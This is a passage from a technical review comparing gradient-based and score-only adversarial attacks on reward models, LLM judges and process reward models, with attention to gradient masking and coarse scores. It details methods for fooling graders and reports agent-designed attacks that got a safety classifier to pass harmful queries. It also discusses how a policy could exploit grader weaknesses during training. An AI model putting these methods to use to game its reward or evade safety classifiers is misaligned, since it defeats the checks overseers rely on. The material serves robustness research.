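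Tiwari and colleagues also used a relaxation, Gumbel-softmax, in the failed attack on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B described in the first section. That attack may have failed because of discretisation error, masking or real robustness.

### Score-only wins without a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged that gradient attacks on language models were still unreliable. *Claudini* shows how much the strength of these attacks varies. It compared 33 existing attacks on five open language models, with equal computation for each attack. Each attack had to find 15 tokens that would make the model output a randomly chosen sequence of 10 tokens. The table gives the average loss for some of these attacks and for one designed by an AI agent. A lower loss means a stronger attack.

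| Attack | Type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed attack | Relaxation | 1.85 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist | 4.43 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 |
| LLS | Score-only | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |
| Reg-Relax | Relaxation | 16.48 |
| COLD-Attack | Relaxation | 17.77 |

LLS was the strongest of the four score-only methods. It beat three of the gradient-based relaxations in the table but lost heavily to GCG. Someone who compared LLS with COLD-Attack alone would have suspected masked gradients in the same models where the comparison with GCG gives no reason for suspicion. Some of these attacks may be stronger on their original tasks, because the researchers removed components specific to jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). For example, they removed two of COLD-Attack's three loss terms.

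Even GCG fell far short of the best possible result. The researchers knew that solutions existed, since 15 tokens leave enough room for the 10-token target itself. One of their agents, running GPT-5.5, put the target into the starting text, and the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B fell to 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG. In the second section's terms, the model had a great deal of obscurity to GCG, although nobody had tried to defend it.

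Score-only attacks can also beat gradient attacks on graders without a defence. Tamber and colleagues found that word replacements proposed by a separate language model fooled an ordinary reward model slightly more often than HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps did.

### The reply that a better attack restores the yardstick

Defenders of the comparison can accept all this, because the subset argument concerns the best possible attack with access to the weights. A weak gradient attack doesn't refute it, whether on text or on images. When PGD failed on k-winners-take-all, researchers found a better gradient attack, and they could do the same for text.

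Several methods are meant to improve the swap estimate itself. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that the estimate combines how well a swap lines up with the gradient and how far it moves, so a long jump in a poor direction can outrank a shorter one in a good direction. Their attack first selects the tokens with the best direction and only then takes distance into account. This would not help in the worked example, because both tokens lie exactly in the direction of the gradient and the longer jump would still rank first.

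*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) attacks text-search models and averages the linear estimate over several random token replacements, so that the estimate depends less on the slope at one point. This would help in the worked example, where the slopes at 0.5 and 2 are 0 and −3, which average −1.5. The predicted changes become −0.75 for the token at 0.5 and −3 for the token at 2. Both predictions are wrong, but the better token now comes first.

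Other work changes where the candidates come from or how the search proceeds. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes failures on harder targets to noise in projecting gradients onto tokens and uses a diffusion language model to propose replacements that fit the text on both sides. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's method of choosing swaps but runs several short searches and continues from selected results.

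These repairs can make a large difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 54% for GCG and 100% for a later version, I-GCG. But one of I-GCG's changes is to the wording of the reply that the attack tries to produce, which doesn't apply to a reward model because the attack optimizes the score directly. Its other changes, such as updating several tokens at once and starting from solutions to easier cases, could carry over.

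*Claudini* provides the strongest support for the reply. One of its targets, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, is close to an LLM judge because it reads a written safety policy and decides whether a message is safe. The attacks tried to make it pass 40 harmful queries as safe. The best existing attack succeeded on 47.5%, and the best one designed by an agent succeeded on 80% with the same amount of computation. The agents mostly recombined published methods and tuned their settings. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should withstand this kind of automated search before anyone accepts that it is robust.

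However, an attack that is stronger on average may still be weak on the grader under test. One of the two agent-designed attacks that tied for the best average reduced the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.27, far below GCG's 7.62. On Llama-2-7B it reached only 4.49, slightly worse than GCG's 4.15, and GCG with tuned settings reached 3.05.

Many of the improvements to gradient attacks make fuller use of true losses or let another model propose the candidates. If such an attack matches a score-only attack, the tester has a better bound on the grader's worst-case error but still doesn't know whether the grader's gradients contributed.

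A tester can at least check that an attack works on problems with known answers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses brute force to find prompts that make a model produce a rare piece of text, then has the attack search the same set of prompts. Since a solution is known to exist, any failure is due to the attack. For a grader, a tester could let the attack swap one token at any of ten positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives about 500,000 texts, few enough to score them all. If the attack misses the texts that fool the grader in this small set, it is not reliable enough to compare against on larger ones. Finding them doesn't show that it will work on larger sets, because errors can build up over many swaps.

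On text, a score-only attack may beat a gradient attack because of discretisation error alone, so the comparison needs a baseline from a reference grader. Suppose that on a defended grader, a score-only attack succeeds on 60% of items and a gradient attack on 35%, a lead of 25 points. If the score-only attack leads by 23 points on the same grader without its defence, nearly all of the gap was there before the defence was added. If the gradient attack instead leads by 10 points on the undefended grader, the defence is a much more likely cause.

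## What a score-only attack can learn from text and coarse scores

Score-only attacks may be weak on text too, not only gradient attacks. A score-only attack needs small input changes that don't alter the correct grade, and scores fine enough to show the effect of those changes. Attacks on image classifiers usually have both, but an attack on a text grader may have neither. In that case, a failed score-only attack provides almost no evidence about the grader.

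The three views differ on a second point, which is how to treat coarse scores. People who trust the comparison between gradient and score-only attacks would give the score-only attack better feedback and run it again. Sceptics see coarse scores as another reason both attacks can fail on a grader that is easy to fool. People who test a grader by training a policy on it treat coarse scores as part of the grader, because the policy will receive the same scores.

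### Why finite differences fail on text

SPSA, the finite-difference attack from the second section, measures a slope by querying the model at x + δv and x − δv. If x is an image, both points are also images, but if x is text, usually neither point corresponds to a text. Token IDs are arbitrary labels, so token 5,001 may have nothing to do with token 5,000, and adding 1 to an ID isn't a small step. Adding δv to the token embeddings is a small step, but the result, like the free vectors in the previous section, almost never corresponds to real text.

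An attacker can still measure how much a real edit, such as replacing one word, changes the score, but this gives a difference between two scores rather than a slope. A word replacement has no opposite, so the attacker can't step both ways as SPSA does. Averaging many score differences recovers a gradient on images but not on text, because replacing "big" with "large" reveals almost nothing about the effect of the thousands of other tokens that could go in the same place.

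An edit may also change the correct grade. Uesato and colleagues assume that the permitted changes are too small to alter the correct label, but no limit on the number of changed characters or words can guarantee this for text.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms. The replacements often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the rules to better preserve meaning and grammar lowered the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points. A tester therefore has to choose between loose rules, which may allow texts that deserve their higher scores, and strict rules, which may leave the search few edits to try.

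Edits can also move the boundaries between tokens. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives the example of a search that chooses the tokens "abc" and "def" when the target's tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef", so the model receives different tokens from the ones the search chose. Converting each candidate to text and tokenizing it again before scoring it avoids this problem, and the paper reports that doing so did not reduce the attack's success.

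Even with this remedy, shifting the token boundaries can change the score. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, isolated this effect by splitting one token in two without changing the text. They tried 526 such splits on the language model OLMo-2-7B and measured the probability of a chosen continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10%, and 39.2% of splits raised it. The most damaging split made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

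The tokenizer wouldn't normally produce these splits, and the model wasn't acting as a grader, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the experiment suggests that a one-character edit could change a score partly by altering the token boundaries.

### Where the edits come from

A score-only attack on text has no slope to follow, so it has to propose complete edits, score the results and keep the best. The main methods differ in how they propose edits and how many queries they need.

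| Method | How it proposes edits | Queries to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Inserts, deletes or swaps characters or words | One per candidate, and many candidates are useless |
| Masked-language-model swaps | Asks a model trained to fill in blanks for words that fit the surrounding text | One per candidate |
| LLM-written rewrites | Asks a language model for a new version, using the results of earlier attempts | One per rewrite |
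| Trained attacker | Learns from the target's scores which edits to propose | Few per text after training, but many during training |

A rewrite can change many words at once, so it may reach texts that a series of single edits would miss. Rewriting is also the method most likely to improve the answer, and if the answer does improve, the higher score is justified.

For methods that make one edit at a time, the attacker also needs a way to combine edits. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. With 200 words and 20 replacements for each, this comes to about 10²⁶⁴. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared several ways of searching such a set:

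- Importance ranking deletes each word in turn to see how much the score changes, then replaces the words in order of importance.
- Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, changes them at random and combines the more successful ones.
- Greedy search tries every replacement for every word and keeps the best, then repeats.
- Beam search does the same for several partial solutions at once.

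The table gives the approximate number of queries for the 200-word example, based on how each method's query count grows. The other columns give the success rates that Yoo and colleagues measured on a BERT classifier of restaurant and business reviews, with replacements from three sources. WordNet and HowNet are databases of word meanings.

| Search | Queries for 200 words | Word embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
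|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 4,000 | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Genetic search, 60 texts for 20 rounds | 24,000 | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Greedy search | 800,000 | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 6,400,000 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |

The searches in the experiment used far fewer queries, averaging between 189 and 19,810 per review, partly because they stopped as soon as they succeeded. Changing the search method while keeping the same source of replacements changed the success rate by 6 to 13 percentage points, whereas changing the source while keeping the same search method changed it by more than 50. The word lists alone don't explain this larger effect, because the rules for acceptable replacements also differed between sources. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the feasible set.

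In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that most black-box attacks guess their edits from outside knowledge and ignore what they could learn from the target. They used reinforcement learning to train a masked language model to attack one classifier. The reward combined similarity to the original text with the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the attack reduced its accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text, not counting the queries used in training.

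The method also depends on fine-grained scores. If the classifier had returned only its label, most edits would have left the label unchanged, and the attacker could not have told which of them were more promising.

Two score-only attacks can also give different results on the same grader. Tamber and colleagues tested random edits and swaps from a masked language model, using the same beam search and budget for both. Against an ordinary reward model, the random edits succeeded on 93.3% of rejected answers and the swaps on 99.3%. After several kinds of adversarial training, the random edits succeeded on 62.7% and the swaps on 97.0%. The training had included random edits but no swaps from a masked language model. A tester who used only random edits would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

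Outside knowledge also complicates the subset argument, which depends on the attacker with the weights having everything the score-only attacker has. A gradient attack that chooses its swaps from the grader's gradient lacks the masked language model that the score-only attack uses. If the score-only attack does better, the gradient attack still missed inputs that fool the grader, but the extra model may explain the difference. The comparison is fairer if both attacks use the same list of candidates and differ only in how they choose from it.

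### A grade that hides an improvement

Suppose an LLM judge grades answers from 1 to 5. It gives one bad answer a 4 with probability 0.70 and a 5 with probability 0.30. An edit changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45.

| Version | Probability of a 4 | Probability of a 5 | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Edited | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |

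If the judge always returns its most likely grade, it gives both versions a 4. The edit has gone three quarters of the way to making a 5 the most likely grade, and another edit with the same effect would raise the probability of a 5 to 0.60. But a search that keeps only edits that raise the grade will discard the first edit and never try the second on top of it. A search that also accepts ties can keep the first edit, but it can't distinguish that edit from one that lowers the probability of a 5 to 0.15.

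Ties are common even between answers that differ by much more than one edit. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges grade chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. They reported each judge's agreement with GPT-4's preferences with ties counted as wrong and again with ties counted as right, and the difference is the share of ties. On a five-point scale, 42.5% of pairs tied for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 69.0% for InternLM2.5 20B. On a ten-point scale, these shares fell to 27.1% and 33.8%. Scores also bunched near the top, and some judges gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

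A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scales with 9 and 99 grades. When each judge returned its most likely grade, the finer scale reduced ties from 35% to 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B but increased them from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. On the 9-grade scale, the expected grade, calculated from the judge's probabilities, still favoured the better response in about 70% of tied pairs.

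### Sampled grades

A judge that samples its grade will sometimes give the edited answer a 5 and the original a 4, so the improvement can now show up in the scores, but it is hard to detect. With one grade for each version, the edited answer scores higher 31.5% of the time, lower 16.5% of the time, and the same 52% of the time. An edit with no effect would score higher 21% of the time.

Averaging reduces the noise. The variance of a single grade is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for the original and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for the edited version. With n grades for each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

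√((0.21 + 0.2475) / n)

The true difference is 0.15. For this to equal two standard errors, n must be 0.4575 / 0.075², or about 82. Testing one edit therefore takes 164 grades. Even then, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time.

An attack that compares many edits needs far more queries. GCG tries 512 candidate edits at each step, and grading each one 82 times would take about 42,000 queries. Even if none of the edits had any effect, about 12 would pass the two-standard-error test by chance.

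Noise can also stall a search that keeps the best grade so far. The original answer has a 30% chance of receiving a 5 the first time it is graded, and no edit can then beat that grade. A tester who grades the unchanged answer ten times and counts any 5 as a success will also record a false success 97% of the time. Grading the final text again with fresh samples avoids this error.

Some judges are much noisier than others. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten grades for each response at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the output is. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of grades matched the response's most common grade, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

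At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely token, but its outputs can still differ between runs. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found that only about 47% of the written solutions generated at this setting were identical from one run to the next. A judge that writes out its reasoning may vary in the same way.

### Recovering the signal from token probabilities

A judge that returns the probability of each grade makes the 82 repetitions unnecessary. If p(k) is the probability of grade k, the expected grade is:

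S = Σ k p(k)

In the example, one query for each version reveals the rise from 4.30 to 4.45. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different probability distributions can give the same discrete grade but different expected grades, as they do in the example. The expected grade also loses information. A judge certain to give a 4 and a judge equally likely to give a 3 or a 5 both have an expected grade of 4, although only the second would ever give a 5.

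Probabilities are just as useful for judges that answer "Yes" or "No". Gulati and Wunder asked three language models whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems, the figure was 0.873 using the probability of "Yes" but only 0.582 using the one-word verdict. The gap shows how much information a one-word verdict can discard, but not how well either signal would guide an attack, because the study compared different solutions rather than edited versions of one.

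The probabilities needn't cover the whole vocabulary. Commercial services that return probabilities often give them for only the 20 most likely tokens. When Gulati and Wunder used only these, the figure changed by less than 0.0001, because the verdict words were nearly always among those 20.

Saturation is a greater problem. Between 68% and 96% of the "Yes" probabilities in each experiment were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. A service that rounded them to two decimal places would make most of these answers look alike. Without such rounding, many differences survived: 1,319 solutions graded by Gemma 3 had 144 distinct values, and no more than 64 shared the same one. To make changes near 0 and 1 easier to see, a tester can use the log-odds:

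log P(Yes) − log P(No)

This is the difference between the two words' logits, so it doesn't flatten as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

Token probabilities help less if the judge reasons before it answers. Suppose a judge's reasoning leads to an almost certain 4 in 70% of runs and an almost certain 5 in the other 30%. The probabilities in any one run then give an expected grade close to 4 or 5, so the tester again needs dozens of runs to measure the average of 4.30. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning similarly narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's grades for single responses. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

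Some judges don't follow the instruction to answer with only a grade or a "Yes", so the probabilities where the grade or "Yes" should appear mean little. Girrbach and colleagues found this with Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. They recovered a usable score with a probe, a small model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. However, a probe requires access to the judge's weights, and because it is a different grader, an edit that raises its score may not raise the judge's grade.

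### Comparisons in place of scores

A tester who can't get probabilities or enough samples can show the judge both versions and ask which is better. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that this can work where asking for a number fails. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, a model nearly always replied 0, 5 or 95. Its choices between two inputs followed its internal scores much more closely. Most of its errors were missed improvements, which slow a search but don't misdirect it.

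The number of queries saved depends on how reliable the comparisons are. If the judge prefers the better version 75% of the time, 12 comparisons are enough to distinguish that preference from chance at two standard errors, whereas the sampled grades in the example took 164 queries. If it does so only 60% of the time, the tester needs 96 comparisons. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the tester also has to run the comparisons in both orders.

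Theory gives some support for replacing scores with comparisons. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies searches for the minimum of a function when every measurement is noisy. With T measurements of the function's value, the error can shrink no faster than 1/√T. The paper gives a method that reaches this rate using only comparisons, even if they become less reliable as the two values get closer. With noisy gradients, the error can shrink like 1/T. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 100 times as many scores or comparisons, but only ten times as many gradients. These results apply to smooth, bowl-shaped functions of continuous inputs, and a grader's score over possible texts is not such a function.

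Comparisons can also contradict the grades. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, *TrustJudge* reports a conflict in 23.32% of pairs. This count includes pairs where the judge gave equal grades but picked a winner when comparing the two responses, and in those pairs the comparison gives a search information that the grades don't. In other pairs, the judge preferred the response with the lower grade. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A search that follows them could return to its starting response even though the judge preferred each new response to the last.

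A comparison can suggest which edits to keep, but the final text must still meet the success condition under the judge's original grading prompt; otherwise, the attack has succeeded only against a different grader.

### Telling a coarse grader from a robust one

Rounding and sampling can hide a grader's weaknesses from score-only attacks, much as flat or noisy gradients hide them from gradient attacks. This can distort a comparison between the two kinds of attack, because a tester who has the weights usually lets the gradient attack use the judge's probabilities but gives the score-only attack only the grades.

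Suppose the gradient attack succeeds on 40% of items and the score-only attack on 5%. This would usually suggest that the gradients are sound. Then the tester gives the score-only attack the judge's expected grade instead of its most likely one, and the attack's success rate rises to 60%. The gradient attack had missed many inputs that fool the judge, and the rounded grades had hidden this. Image researchers rarely had this problem because their score-only attacks usually received the classifier's full set of scores.

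Different kinds of access reveal different reasons for a failed score-only attack.

| Reason for the failure | What the tester needs | What the tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Grade probabilities or the unrounded score | The expected grade changes while the reported grade stays the same |
| Sampling | Grade probabilities if the judge answers directly, or many repeated grades if it reasons first | Edits that looked alike have different averages |
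| Saturation | Logits or unrounded log probabilities | The log-odds change while the probability stays near 0 or 1 |
| Deliberately altered scores | The grader with the alteration switched off | The attack succeeds on the original scores |
| Poor proposals | Another source of edits, with no further access to the grader | The new edits succeed with the same scores |

An outside tester who receives only the most likely grade can't make most of these checks. Repeating the query doesn't help, because it returns the same grade every time. If the attack still fails with finer scores and better proposals, robustness becomes a more plausible explanation, although a longer search might still succeed.

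For a developer who plans to train on the judge, the reported grade matters more than the hidden one. If the judge samples its grades, the edit in the example raises an answer's grade by 0.15 on average, and training can pick up this advantage over thousands of responses without testing the edit 82 times. If the judge always returns its most likely grade, the edit doesn't change the reported grade by itself, and the policy gains only when it happens to combine the edit with another. A test with expected grades would find this weakness in both cases, but how easily a policy could learn to exploit it depends on which kind of grade the developer trains on.

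## What attack comparisons on reward models show

A reward model returns an unrounded number, so a score-only attack on it avoids the ties and sampling noise that hinder attacks on LLM judges. Reward models are also the graders most like the image classifiers on which researchers developed the comparison between gradient and score-only attacks. Two studies from early 2026 come closest to making that comparison on reward models. Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models with and without gradients, before and after adversarial training. Tiwari and colleagues attacked process reward models with gradients, then trained language models on scores from those same reward models. Neither team was testing for gradient masking, and both left out runs that would help detect it.

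### One search with three sources of edits

Tamber and colleagues built their main reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and attacked 300 rejected answers, three for each prompt. Three of their attacks used the same beam search. At each step, it made 16 edited copies of each of the 16 best versions, scored the 256 copies and kept the best 16 versions, at most eight of them from the previous step. It stopped at the first success or after 512 steps.

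The attacks differed only in the source of their edits. The random attack changed characters and words at random, HotFlip used the reward model's gradient to propose token swaps, and the masked-model attack took its swaps from ModernBERT-large, a masked language model.

Like GCG, this version of HotFlip chose among its proposed edits by their true scores, so it could still make progress even if the gradients were useless. It had a large budget of up to 131,072 candidates per answer. Running it on one reward model took about 24 hours on a single high-end GPU.

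### The change in the gap

For each response x, HotFlip training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

w · max(0, r(x′) − r(x))²

Here x′ is the response after one gradient-guided change, r is the reward model's score and w sets the strength of the training. If the original response scores 3.0 and x′ scores 3.5, the penalty is 0.25w. Tamber and colleagues set w to 1/64, 1/2 and 16 for weak, medium and strong training. The table gives the attack success rates, with leads in percentage points.

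| Reward model | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Masked-model lead over HotFlip | Random-edit lead over HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Weak HotFlip training | 87.7% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 5.0 | −6.0 |
| Medium HotFlip training | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| Strong HotFlip training | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% | 47.7 | −11.7 |

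Against the reference grader, which had no adversarial training, masked-model swaps led HotFlip by 12 answers out of 300. After medium adversarial training, they led by 86, an increase of 24.7 percentage points. Random edits went from six answers behind HotFlip to 16 ahead.

This looks like masking by the standards of image research. Both score-only attacks beat the gradient attack on the trained model, although one of them had previously lost to it. Masked-model swaps fooled the trained model on at least 86 answers where HotFlip failed. HotFlip can replace any token with any other, so it could have made most of the same changes. The trained model's obscurity to HotFlip, as Uesato and colleagues use the term, was therefore at least about 0.29, compared with at least 0.04 for the reference grader.

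The change of 24.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is about 3 points if the 300 answers are independent, and only about 5.5 even if the three answers to each prompt always succeed or fail together. The shift in favour of random edits is about 7 points with a standard error of about 4, and it reversed under strong training, so little can be concluded from it.

### What random edits reveal about the gradient

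Random edits are a more useful control. If training had only redirected the reward model's gradients, random edits would fool it as often as before, because they don't use gradients. But medium HotFlip training lowered the success rate of random edits by 19.6 points and that of HotFlip by 27.0. Strong training lowered them by 63.0 and 53.3 points, respectively. Most of the drop in HotFlip's success rate therefore seems to have a cause that also affects gradient-free attacks.

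Results from other kinds of training support the same conclusion. Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models on random edits, a method that never computes a gradient with respect to the input. At the strongest setting, HotFlip succeeded on 70.0% of answers and masked-model swaps on 95.0%. This 25.0-point gap developed although nothing in the training directly encouraged changes to the model's gradients. HotFlip also beat random edits by 40.3 points on this model, which would be surprising if the gradients were useless, though token swaps and character edits also differ in other ways.

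Training on one-step changes to the token embeddings is the closest match to the one-step training that masked gradients in Gomes's image classifier. Here it had little effect on the gap between masked-model swaps and HotFlip. The swaps led by 5.3 points after medium training and by 6.0 after strong training.

A wide gap can also appear without adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which to the researchers' knowledge had not been adversarially trained.

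| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Masked-model lead over HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 8.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 21.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 5.7 |

HotFlip had the same success rate on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the reward model with medium HotFlip training. A tester who treated a 20-point lead as a sign of masking would have flagged a model with no known defence and passed two related models. The size of the lead is very hard to interpret without a reference grader.

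### Garbled text and readable text

An obvious alternative explanation to gradient masking is that the model overfit to one attack. It was trained on HotFlip swaps, so overfitting should weaken HotFlip more than other attacks. This happened in the medium setting, but in the strong setting random edits lost more effectiveness than HotFlip did, so the model learned more than resistance to HotFlip.

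The model may have learned to give low scores to garbled text. Doing so would avoid nearly all of the training penalty, because the altered responses would then score lower than the originals. Tamber and colleagues observe that HotFlip and random edits both tend to produce nonsense, while masked-model swaps are much more readable. Low scores for garbled text would therefore protect the model from HotFlip and random edits, but much less from fluent edits. This explanation accounts for all three columns of the HotFlip results without gradient masking, although nobody has tested it directly.

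The gap may also reflect edits that deserve their higher scores. In one published demonstration, the rejected answer gave instructions for building a program that generates racial slurs, and the chosen answer was a refusal. After 195 masked-model swaps, the later part of the rejected answer warned that sharing such content was dangerous and could not be allowed. The answer was still bad because its opening steps still gave instructions, but its ending was closer to the refusal. Tamber and colleagues note that many single masked-model swaps may be valid in context.

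This could explain the growth of the gap as well as its size. An ideal grader would give a higher score to an improved answer but never to garbled text. As a reward model approached that ideal, the gap would widen, because HotFlip's success rate would fall towards zero while masked-model swaps that improved the answer would still succeed. Human ratings of the 291 successful masked-model edits would show how many improved the answer.

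The permitted edits also differ in smaller ways. HotFlip keeps the number of tokens fixed, whereas random edits can lengthen or shorten an answer. A word swap can also change the token count, because ModernBERT and Llama split text into tokens differently. These differences existed before the training, so they explain part of the original gap better than they explain its growth.

### Success rates near the ceiling

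A change in percentage points can mislead when the success rates start near 100%. Against the reference grader, masked-model swaps failed on only two answers and HotFlip failed on 14. If training made every answer harder to attack by the same factor, the stronger attack would still succeed nearly every time within its budget, while the weaker one would begin to run out of budget. The gap between their success rates would grow even though training had affected both attacks equally.

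Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) reduces this problem. For the reference grader, the odds were 298/2 = 149 for masked-model swaps and 286/14 = 20.4 for HotFlip, a ratio of 7.3. After medium training they were 291/9 = 32.3 and 205/95 = 2.16, a ratio of 15.0. The ratio doubled, but if masked-model swaps had failed on one answer instead of two before the training, it would have started at 14.6 and hardly changed. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap grew in odds, although it clearly grew in percentage points.

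Step counts can vary more widely, but the published averages are ambiguous. Tamber and colleagues' description of the method says that they recorded each failed search as 512 steps, while the caption of their main results describes the average as the number of steps for a successful attack. If the caption is right, random edits that succeeded after the strongest HotFlip training would have needed an average of 403 of the 512 available steps. The description of the method is more plausible, and it allows the failures to be subtracted. For random edits after medium training, for example, the published average is 226 steps. Over 300 answers, that makes 67,800 steps, of which the 79 failures account for 40,448. The 221 successes account for the remaining 27,352, or about 124 each.

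| Reward model | Random edits: published average / successes only | HotFlip: published average / successes only | Masked-model swaps: published average / successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98 / 68 | 94 / 73 | 49 / 45 |
| Medium HotFlip training | 226 / 124 | 258 / 140 | 76 / 63 |
| Strong HotFlip training | 403 / 153 | 382 / 202 | 140 / 97 |

After medium training, successful HotFlip attacks took 1.9 times as many steps and successful random edits took 1.8 times as many. If the gradient had lost its direction, HotFlip should have slowed more than random edits, which don't use the gradient. After strong training, HotFlip took 2.8 times as many steps and random edits 2.2 times as many, but HotFlip also succeeded on 35 more answers, which were probably among the harder ones and may explain some of the difference. Masked-model swaps took 1.4 times as many steps after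 medium training and 2.1 times as many after strong training, so some of the robustness carried over even to the attack that training affected least.

The same counts show that HotFlip was a weak test for lost gradient information even before the training. Tamber and colleagues ran the three attacks on a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. HotFlip needed 16 steps on average, compared with 34 for masked-model swaps and 63 for random edits, so the gradient helped a lot. On the undefended reward model, HotFlip needed almost as many steps as random edits and about twice as many as masked-model swaps. The comparison is loose because the retriever was much smaller and had a different success condition. But HotFlip hardly beat random edits on the reward model before the training, so it can't show much loss of gradient information afterwards.

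### The effect of a small budget

Tamber and colleagues based their warning about small attack budgets on random edits against two retrievers, one ordinary and one with strong random-edit training.

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% | 62.9 points |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% | 21.7 points |

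The larger search can score 16 times as many candidates. A tester using only the smaller search would have concluded that the trained retriever resisted more than 90% of attacks.

They did not publish the same check for reward models, but it matters for interpreting those results. Random edits succeeded on only 30.3% of answers after strong HotFlip training, and a search of several thousand steps might raise that figure considerably. A change in the gap could also shrink or reverse with more steps. If HotFlip matched masked-model swaps when given four times as many steps, its gradients would have been useful but slow to lead to successful edits.

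### Training on the hardened reward models

Reinforcement learning provides a check that doesn't depend on the grader's gradients. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an ordinary reward model and two that had received a combination of HotFlip, random-edit, embedding and inserted-sentence training. An LLM judge then compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts.

With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained on the ordinary one and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The policies trained on the strongly trained reward model did about as well. All of these differences were statistically significant. Policies trained on the hardened reward models also tended to drift less from their starting point.

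Redirected gradients alone could not have produced this result, because the policy never used them. Better ordinary accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the strongly trained reward model had a slightly higher loss on held-out preferences than the ordinary one, yet its policies still did better. The evidence that the improvement is real is fairly good, but the improvement is small, and the judge is a learned grader that may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

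The policy results don't settle what happened in the HotFlip comparison. The policies trained on reward models with 8 billion parameters, while the attacks targeted ones with 3 billion, and nobody trained a policy on a reward model that had received HotFlip training alone. After the combined training, masked-model swaps succeeded against the smaller model on 97.0% of answers. So an attack can succeed almost every time on a reward model even when its training method leads to better policies. People who prefer to test a grader with the optimiser that will train on it can fairly cite this result.

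### A process reward model that resisted the gradient

Tiwari and colleagues report a result closer to classic gradient masking, in which a gradient attack fails outright and a search without gradients succeeds. The table gives the highest mean score their Gumbel-softmax attack reached on the eight flawed solutions from the first section, for different numbers of added tokens.

| Grader | Score used | Position of the tokens | No tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
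|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Last step | After the solution | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Last step | After the solution | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Lowest step | Before the solution | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

On the smallest grader, the tokens also worked on new problems, raising the mean score of eight other flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. On the Qwen grader, every version of the attack ended with a score below that of the unaltered solutions.

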